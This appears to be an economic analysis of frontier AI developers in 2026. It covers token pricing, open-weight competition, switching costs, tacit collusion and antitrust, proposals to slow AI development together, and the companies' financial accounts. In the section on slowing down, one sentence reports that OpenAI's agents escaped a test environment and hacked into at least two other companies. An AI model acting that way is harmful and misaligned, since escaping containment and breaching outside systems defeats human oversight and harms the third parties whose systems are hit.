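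Customers ultimately care about the cost of a finished task, which depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it has to try again. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same price per token, but when they tied on Artificial Analysis' index in September, Fable cost more than twice as much per task, so it must have used far more tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3, designed for long agent jobs, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5. With that increase, a request would cost 2.4 times as much even if the price per token fell fivefold.

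Average prices can also fall without any developer cutting a price. Suppose a company buys all its tokens at $10 per million, then moves half its work to a model that costs 50 cents. Its average price drops to $5.25.

This happened on a large scale in July 2026 at Vercel, a company whose AI Gateway routes requests from customers' software to many models. The average price per token fell 13.6%, but Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) calculates that the price would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. OpenAI's average price fell 42% in a month because its cheapest GPT-5 model accounted for 85% of the growth in its tokens.

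Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks what its business customers buy, found a similar decline. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. Ramp attributes the decline partly to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and a shift towards cheaper models.

### More than half the tokens, a seventh of the money

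Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 56% in August, but their share of spending grew much less. The table's June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), its July figures from Vercel, and its August figures from TechCentral.ie.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
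|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

In *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calculated from the August figures that a closed-model token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open one.

Open models' gains in usage did little visible harm to Anthropic. Total spending on Vercel's gateway grew by 37% in July, so spending on Claude must have grown by about 46%, even though Claude's share of tokens fell. Customers paid 4.4 times as much for an Anthropic token as for the average token from other providers. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Vercel explains that customers first decide how good a model a task needs and then look for the cheapest one that qualifies, which would mean that DeepSeek and Claude Opus hardly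 compete for the same tasks.

But there is a limit to what customers will pay for the best model. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. On Vercel's gateway, Fable 5's share of all spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, as nine in ten of the teams using it cut back. More of them moved to Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model. Anthropic therefore kept many of these customers but earned less from each token they bought.

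A new model can still win customers at a high price. GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models two days after it joined the gateway. In its first 12 days, it accounted for 7.7% of total spending through the gateway, compared with 3.7% for Fable 5.1, which cost the same.

Vercel's customers aren't typical, because they build software and have already set it up so that changing models takes one line of code. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) estimates that only 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI in June used platforms that offer many models. The median business using these platforms spent $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that paid for AI.

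Large companies also seem less sensitive to price. In the first quarter of 2026, average prices fell by about 15% on the OpenRouter marketplace, while the prices that large companies paid through cloud providers hardly changed, according to YipitData (2026). Vercel's figures therefore probably overstate how much of the whole market's work has moved to open models. But they could also miss some of that work, because Vercel counts only open models that four Chinese labs serve themselves, not those that companies run on their own machines.

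Vercel values every token at its list price, so its figures leave out private discounts. If Anthropic gives larger discounts than its rivals, its real share of spending is below 64%.

### Whether cheaper tokens bring in more money

A price cut increases revenue only if usage grows more than enough to offset it. Revenue stays the same if customers buy 27% more tokens after a 21% cut, or ten times as many after a 90% cut. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told Yeni Şafak that usage was growing fast enough for total AI spending to hold up even after a 90% cut.

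Recent data from Ramp's customers is less encouraging. Their spending on tokens jumped by 42% in July but grew by only 1.5% across August and September, even as they used more tokens, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist Kharazian (2026), found that in October the average token price fell by 21% in a month and AI spending rose by 1.65%. Customers bought just enough extra tokens to offset the lower price, so developers had to process more tokens for almost the same revenue. Their gross profit would have fallen unless serving each token also became cheaper.

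About 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

Growth could come from other kinds of work, such as customer support, which rose from 0.8% of this spending in June to 13.3% in October. But Kharazian expects support teams to choose fast, cheap models, which would add more to usage than to profit.

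Agents working around the clock could also increase usage, but there is little sign of them in Ramp's data. Unsupervised agents would keep working at weekends, but Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. Most use still seems to depend on an employee being at work, which limits how quickly it can grow.

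### When the cheaper model is the better buy

Amazon released Ergo, the open-weight model in the earlier table of lags, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. Which model is the better buy depends on how much a failure costs the customer.

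Let *c* be the cost of one attempt with Opus and *F* the cost of finding and fixing a failure. The average total cost of a task is

Opus: *c* + 0.15*F*

Ergo: 0.1*c* + 0.35*F*

Ergo is cheaper when *F* is less than 4.5*c*. The table uses assumed costs of $2 per attempt with Opus and 20 cents with Ergo. Its last column gives the highest price at which Opus would still be worth choosing.

| Cost of a failure | Average total with Opus | Average total with Ergo | Highest price for an Opus attempt |
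|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.30 | $0.90 | $0.60 |
| $9 | $3.35 | $3.35 | $2.00 |
| $50 | $9.50 | $17.70 | $10.20 |
| $500 | $77.00 | $175.20 | $100.20 |

At $100 an hour, $9 buys less than six minutes of a programmer's time. If fixing a failure takes longer than that, Opus is the better buy even at ten times the price. This helps explain how Anthropic can take most of the spending on coding while cheaper models handle much of the volume. But Amazon chose the test, and the gap between the models on a customer's own work could be larger or smaller than 20 points.

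A customer who can detect failures cheaply, for example by running automated tests, can try Ergo first and send only the failed 35% of tasks to Opus. The average computing cost per task is $0.20 + 0.35 × $2 = $0.90, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. If Opus does as well on each task as it would have without Ergo's earlier attempt, the customer has no more failures than with Opus alone. But Anthropic's revenue from that customer falls by 65%.

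Software that routes work between cheap and expensive models is already on sale. Ramp describes a coding job in which its router gave 58 steps to OpenAI's cheap Luna model and only the last five to the more expensive Sol. Routing works less well when mistakes are hard to detect, such as a bug that no test covers. Expensive models therefore face the least competition from cheap ones on work that is hard to check.

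### How easily customers can leave

In May, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* called the cost of switching from Claude to OpenAI's Codex minimal. Many companies have found switching harder. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working product during the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. Marshall reports that in 45% of cases the new model did worse at first, and the company either reworked the product or went back to the old model.

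Switching models is difficult because of what engineers build around them. They write instructions that suit a particular model, and a harness, the code that feeds it information and controls which tools it can use. Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and have to do so again when they replace it. PayPal decided to fine-tune less for this reason.

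The work of switching models protects a developer less than it seems to. VentureBeat didn't ask whether the new model came from a different company, and upgrading from one Claude model to the next can also require rework. If upgrading and changing developers both take three weeks, the work involved gives the customer no reason to prefer the upgrade.

Switching costs also matter least to the largest customers. Suppose switching takes $20,000 of engineering and cuts a customer's AI bill by 20%. A customer that spends $5,000 a month needs 20 months to recover the cost, by which time several better models will have come out. One that spends $500,000 a month recovers it in six days. Since a small number of businesses provide most of the revenue, engineering costs alone probably can't stop most of it from moving to competitors.

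Businesses' choice of developers has changed quickly. In October 2025, 14.3% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*). Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

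OpenAI may not have lost many customers as Anthropic gained them. Freedom Bunker gives different figures from Ramp's index for October 2025 (16.6% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI), which suggests that Ramp has since revised its data. On those figures, OpenAI's share was the same a year later, while Anthropic's had nearly tripled. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the index counts any payment during the month, so a business that moves 90% of its work to Claude still counts as an OpenAI customer.

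Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the share at 16%, up from 8% a year earlier. In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. A company that already uses both can move work between them without finding a new supplier, so either developer could lose much of a customer's spending before it loses the customer.

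Customers are much less loyal to particular models. Tunguz reports that on OpenRouter, models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of their users through the fifth month, compared with about 80% for Facebook and Instagram. Vercel found that use of a model typically peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026).

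Customers who leave a model often stay with its developer, as the move from Fable 5 to Opus 5 shows. Anthropic has taken at least 61% of Vercel's spending every month since December 2025, even though customers have replaced its models several times. It has kept its share by continually releasing models that customers want, which is expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old.

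US export controls took Fable 5 off the market for three weeks, until 1 July. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway soon returned to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Unless the number of teams grew enormously, most of the earlier users had switched to something else and stayed with it, at least through July.

Contracts don't seem to tie customers closely to a developer either. Businesses that had signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic told Kharazian that customers had the stronger negotiating position and that developers gave discounts for larger commitments (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*). About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker. Many large companies buy models through Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry, which both offer models from several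 developers, so a long cloud contract ties them to Amazon or Microsoft more than to Anthropic.

Agents that accumulate a company's documents and habits could make customers less likely to switch, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Ramp's and Vercel's data can't confirm this because neither company separates customers with this stored context from those without it. The best test would be whether customers with years of stored context stay when a rival offers a clearly better model, but few companies have used agents for that long.

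### Shortages and subsidies

A high price can come from a shortage of chips as well as from a better model, as in the earlier example of two developers with limited capacity. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service got worse in the spring of 2026 because the company lacked computing power. Some of the premium for Claude that spring may therefore disappear as new data centres open. Some customers who left may also have wanted a more reliable service, in which case their leaving is weak evidence of which model they preferred.

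Low prices can mislead in the opposite direction. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are covering the difference. If so, these prices reflect how much investors will pay for market share, and they will rise when that funding runs out.

Ending the subsidies wouldn't necessarily send customers back to the expensive models. If Ergo's price tripled to 60 cents an attempt, Opus would still be the better buy only on tasks where a failure costs more than $7, down from $9 now. On a task where a failure costs $2, an attempt with Ergo would still cost $1.30 on average, including failures, against $2.30 with Opus.

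## Whether developers could keep prices high together

Unlike the sellers in Bertrand's price war, AI developers set prices repeatedly, and each knows that if it cuts its price today, its rivals may cut theirs tomorrow. If that prospect stops all of them from cutting, prices can stay high. Economists call this tacit collusion, which *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) defines as a few sellers coordinating to raise prices or profits without an explicit agreement.

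### When a high price holds

Suppose *N* developers with identical models and costs all charge the same high price and split the customers equally. Together they earn a gross profit of *P* a month, so each earns *P*/*N*. If one developer charges slightly less, it takes every customer and earns nearly all of *P* a month until the others respond by permanently cutting their prices to cost. After that, no developer earns a gross profit.

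Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of a dollar of profit expected next month. It is below 1 because money in hand can earn a return and because next month's profit may never arrive. Keeping the high price is worth

(*P*/*N*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *P* ÷ [*N*(1 − *δ*)]

Undercutting is worth *P*, so the high price holds if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

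The threshold is two-thirds for three developers and five-sixths for six. If three developers share $300 million a month and *δ* is exactly two-thirds, each developer's $100 million a month is worth $300 million today, the same amount it would earn by taking the whole market for one month.

If the cost of capital were the only consideration, almost any number of firms could manage this. At 12% a year, a dollar next month is worth about 99 cents today, which is enough for more than 100 firms. A bigger danger is that someone releases a better model and upsets the arrangement. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of this each month, roughly in line with how long leads have lasted. The number of developers that can keep the price high then depends on how fast they respond to a price cut:

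| Time before rivals respond | Discount factor over that time | Most firms that can hold the price |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.91 | 10 |
| One month | 0.66 | 2 |
| Three months | 0.29 | None |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because they treat all profit after the new model's release as lost. But the formula shows only that a high price could last, and a low price can last too. Firms that can't discuss prices have to find another way to move from a low price to a high one.

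*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) describes how petrol stations in Perth, Australia, managed to keep prices high together. A state scheme published every station's price for the next day. BP, the largest chain, gradually established a pattern of a large increase every Thursday followed by small daily cuts. Its rivals learned to follow this pattern, and margins rose.

### Why this is harder for AI developers

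The EU courts look for three conditions when they assess the risk of tacit collusion, as Oxera's *Package deal* explains. The firms must be able to see each other's behaviour, they must be able to punish a firm that stops colluding, and outsiders must not be able to undercut them.

Developers publish their prices per token, so rivals can see a cut the same day. But large customers negotiate private discounts, and a few of them provide most of the revenue. A developer that loses one of these customers can't easily tell whether a rival offered a private discount or had a better model. A developer could also cut its price in effect without changing the published one, for example by keeping its subscription at $20 a month and letting people use it twice as much.

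A price war is a weaker punishment for undercutting when developers' costs differ. If one developer can serve a task for $1 and the others need $2, a price war brings the price down to about $2, and the low-cost developer still earns almost $1 a task. A developer that is about to release a much better model also has little to fear from its rivals' price cuts. In a chip shortage, a developer with no spare capacity gains little by undercutting its rivals but also can't do much to punish them.

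Fast growth helps developers keep prices high together, because it increases the future profit that a price war would destroy. If the market grew by 10% a month, the discount factor of 0.66 in the table would effectively rise to 0.73, enough for three firms to keep prices high instead of two. But growth also attracts new competitors.

Open-weight models limit how far leading developers could raise prices by colluding. Suppose two leading models are each worth $10 to a buyer on some task, an open model is worth $7, and all three cost $2 to serve. Competition between the two leaders would push their price down to $2. Together they could charge up to $5, but above that the buyer would be better off with the open model at $2. If the open model improved until it was worth $9, the leaders' limit would fall to $3. Bringing the open model's developer into the arrangement wouldn't remove the limit,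 because anyone with enough chips can already run the model and sell access to it.

European merger decisions also suggest that half a dozen developers of unequal size are unlikely to collude tacitly. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007) studied such decisions in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* and found that the European Commission treated tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to two firms of similar size. They contrast this with prosecuted cartels, which had six members on average, often of very different sizes. Perhaps larger groups can collude only if they talk, though the Commission's judgements are indirect evidence of how firms behave.

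### Matching prices and agreeing on them

US law forbids cartels but not tacit collusion, even if customers pay the same price under both. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and executives who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years. But the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it ruled that a lawsuit must include facts that suggest an agreement, beyond the companies behaving alike.

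OpenAI could legally match a price increase announced by Anthropic if it decided to do so by itself, but it would be a crime for the two companies to agree on the increase beforehand. Public announcements can also create legal risk. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines, alleging that they had used a shared fare database to propose increases, see who followed and withdraw the ones that failed. The airlines settled and agreed to stop.

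Silicon Valley's best-known case of collusion was over staff. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach some of one another's employees. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, but a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers later made their executives' emails public. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had written that he wanted the company's no-call rules shared with competitors verbally to avoid a paper trail. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million to end the case in 2015. Intuit, Pixar and the film company Lucasfilm had already paid $20 million.

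Some companies refused to join agreements not to recruit each other's employees. Palm's chief executive told Apple's Steve Jobs that the agreement Jobs proposed was probably illegal, and Facebook refused when Google asked it to limit its recruiting. Facebook's hiring then put pressure on Google to raise pay, much as an open model would put pressure on a cartel to lower prices.

Matthew Gibson's *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* estimates that these agreements reduced salaries at the companies by about 5%. A similar saving on Anthropic's stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 would have been about $110 million, which is small compared with its computing costs. Keeping researchers' knowledge away from rivals could be worth much more. But Meta's $300 million offers suggest that no such agreement covers today's leading researchers.

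### Rivals that invest in each other

Apple and Google had close ties when they made their no-poach agreement, and Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, sat on Apple's board. Frontier developers have closer financial ties. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more, according to Hindustan Times. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their cloud customers and make competing models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it.

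A company that owns part of a rival loses less when its customers switch to that rival. Suppose Google owned 10% of Anthropic, raised Gemini's price and lost customers who had brought in $100 million of profit. If half of that profit went to Anthropic instead, Google's share of it would be $5 million. That would give Google only a weak reason to compete less hard.

Reselling Claude may matter more to cloud companies than renting computing to Anthropic. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's fees to partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to about a sixth of its revenue. A cloud company can therefore earn money even when a customer chooses Claude over the company's own model. Cloud companies' rent from Anthropic depends less on which model customers choose, because Anthropic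 must pay much of it however many customers it has.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that these ties let the cloud companies see its pricing and commercial terms, and that they could favour their own models. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) likewise warned that such deals could give cloud companies sensitive information about AI developers. This information could help a cloud company detect and match a secret discount, which would make discounting less attractive. But it could also help the company undercut the discount and win the customer.

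Chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic can't run xAI's Grok models at the same time, so a rental deal moves capacity from one competitor to another without reducing the total. SpaceX could weaken Anthropic by refusing to renew the deal, but it would lose the rent, and Anthropic could look for another supplier.

### Slowing down together

Developers have openly discussed coordinating the pace of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked for a way to coordinate in future and didn't call for an immediate slowdown (Mowshowitz, *Frontier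 Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The safety argument for slowing down is that AI is improving faster than people's ability to control it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, a week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. But a lab that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Each lab might prefer that they all slow down and still keep going because it fears that the others will not slow down.

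On 12 September Amodei proposed that the companies slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed the idea. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that isn't legally enforceable. It asks each company to have safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. These four measures don't limit prices or the speed of development. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

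In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. One proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

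If developers all delayed their next models, each current model could have longer to earn back its cost. At its estimated rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have earned another $1 billion to $1.5 billion from 60 to 90 more days as OpenAI's main model, enough to cover 20 to 30% of the estimated research cost. That gain depends on rivals also waiting.

Developers could also save on training. Suppose three of them each spend $10 billion a year to keep up with each other. If all three cut this to $6 billion, their ranking might stay the same while each saved $4 billion. But the savings could take years to arrive, because developers have already promised to pay for so many chips.

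If developers slowed their research, they would probably use some of the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic uses much more computing for its own work than for paying customers. Moving a quarter of that internal computing to customers in the first half of 2026 would have increased the customers' share by about 60%. More capacity would tend to lower prices, so slower research could help customers in the short run even if they had to wait longer for better models.

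Slower progress would also make tacit collusion easier, where firms keep prices high without discussing them. If the monthly chance that a new model upsets the arrangement fell from one in three to one in five, the discount factor for a one-month response would rise from 0.66 to 0.79. Four firms, rather than two, could then keep prices high.

But a slowdown could also help followers, because they can keep copying at the same rate while research slows. In the earlier model of a leader and a follower, with *r* and *s* both equal to 1, a 20% gap shrinks to about 16% in three months and 12% in six. If the time between generations doubled from three months to six, the follower would therefore be closer to the leader when the next generation arrived. This effect would be smaller if the follower soon ran out of new ideas to copy.

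Competitors outside the agreement would gain more, because they could keep working at full speed. Amodei wrote that US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Delaying three generations by 75 days each would use up more than seven months. The waiting rule might also favour followers directly. If it stopped a leader from using its new model for research but let the leader sell it, a rival outside the rule could buy access and use the model for research first.

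*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but a leader also has the most to lose if followers catch up. Lower training costs would be a more dependable benefit to Anthropic than a longer lead.

### Antitrust cover and regulatory capture

Amodei's September essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that labs could have certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, saying the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable.

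According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It doesn't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It alleges an agreement about the pace of AI development, not prices, so it isn't evidence of price-fixing. The companies' business ties and the conditions that could make tacit collusion possible aren't evidence of price-fixing either, and their recent price cuts are evidence against it.

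A safety agreement could still be illegal without any discussion of prices. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and a joint pause could look like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares several ways to arrange it:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk, because there is no agreement.
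- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when a failed safety test should trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend but still risky.
- If the labs formally agree with one another to pause, the risk is highest.

The features that would make a pause work, such as monitoring and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed. Safety may not be a sufficient defence. Engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

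Existing antitrust exemptions, including a law on research joint ventures, would give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead suggests that regulators explain when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A law requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds would be the clearest solution, since obeying it wouldn't be a conspiracy. Gold (2026) reports that some senators sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill.

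David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the labs want protection from competitors. In September he told them to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses use, according to VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

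Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company seeking only its own advantage would probably have asked for the opposite of both. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

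Even sincere safety rules can keep competitors out. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue but would be 40% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million. A newcomer building a frontier model must already raise billions for chips and research, so the extra cost would rarely decide whether it entered. But the same requirement could ruin a company that adapts a small model for hospitals or factories. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger if the law covers such models than if it applies only to frontier developers.

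## What the companies' accounts show

If competition is eroding frontier developers' profits, their accounts should eventually show it. The first detailed public accounts came in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. Anthropic left third-quarter revenue blank in that version and added it in an amendment on 2 November, according to the National Law Review (2026). PYMNTS (2026) had earlier reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%, but the amended prospectus gives $16.96 billion and 15%.

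OpenAI is still private. Its figures come from documents it gave investors, which reporters later saw, so outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI calculated them.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing cost | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | About −13% |
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
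| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI, first (reported) | $5.7 billion | No public total | −$9.3 billion | −122% |
| OpenAI, second (reported) | $6.7 billion | No public total | −$12.3 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third (reported) | $10.0 billion | No public total | No public figure | −109% |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including stock paid to employees. The adjusted margin is that result as a percentage of revenue, excluding stock pay and some other items.

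Anthropic's rows use figures from its amended prospectus, as given in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). First-quarter revenue comes from Fortune (2026), and the other first-quarter figures are totals for longer periods minus the later quarters. Computing costs for the first two quarters are estimates based on the second-quarter ratio reported by Tom's Hardware, $2.08 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing.

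OpenAI's first-quarter figures come from two 2026 articles in The Decoder, *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* and *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen* gives the second-quarter operating loss.

OpenAI's third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion excludes stock pay, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. The comparable figure for Anthropic is an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, not the $567 million loss that news reports set beside OpenAI's. OpenAI's stock pay was more than $2 billion in each of the first two quarters, so its full operating loss in the third was probably about $13 billion.

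### Cloud sales and stock pay

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic reports gross revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some cloud sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, a developer that reports gross revenue records $100 of sales and a $20 expense, while one that reports net revenue records $80 of sales. Their profits are identical, but the first developer's reported revenue is 25% higher.

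Partner fees explain less than half of the gap between Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's $10 billion. Those fees and marketing together equaled about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the same share from its third-quarter revenue would leave about $13.7 billion, and even that subtracts too much because it includes marketing.

Stock pay makes more difference to OpenAI than to Anthropic. In the first quarter it equalled about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and counting it lowers the margin from −122% to −163%. For Anthropic, it was about 13% of revenue in the first half. Over nine months, Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $4.1 billion but an operating loss of $1.3 billion. The difference came mostly from stock pay and matching employees' donations.

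A measure of durable profit should count stock pay as an expense, since developers would otherwise have to pay researchers in cash or lose them to rivals. The donations are less clearly a cost of staying in business.

### Why Anthropic lost $104 billion on paper

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. Nearly all of the loss came from convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments.

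Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in exchange for a note that converts into shares then worth $1 billion. If the company becomes five times as valuable, the investor can claim shares worth $5 billion. The company's accounts show a liability of $5 billion and a loss of $4 billion, although it hasn't paid anyone anything.

Changes of this kind made up $94.3 billion of Anthropic's net loss. Another $10.4 billion came mainly from recording the assets and liabilities in its financing deals with partners. The charge for notes and similar instruments has grown with the company's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first operating profit but had a net loss of $66.3 billion.

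The investors record the opposite. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in the first quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A similar charge made up $12.4 billion of OpenAI's $21.3 billion net loss that quarter.

Noteholders gain at the expense of other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of a more valuable company. But the charge isn't evidence about whether selling AI is profitable, and it is largest when investors are most optimistic. Mowshowitz treats the notes as effectively already converted into shares.

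Cash flow can also be misleading. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half despite an operating loss, partly because of the timing of customer and supplier payments. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter but used only $3.7 billion of cash.

### What serving costs and what training costs

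Anthropic spent 88% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 15% a year later. OpenAI's cost of revenue, mostly inference, was $3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 61% of revenue (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*). OpenAI also spent $8.6 billion on research and development, and its gross profit of $2.2 billion covered only about a quarter of that.

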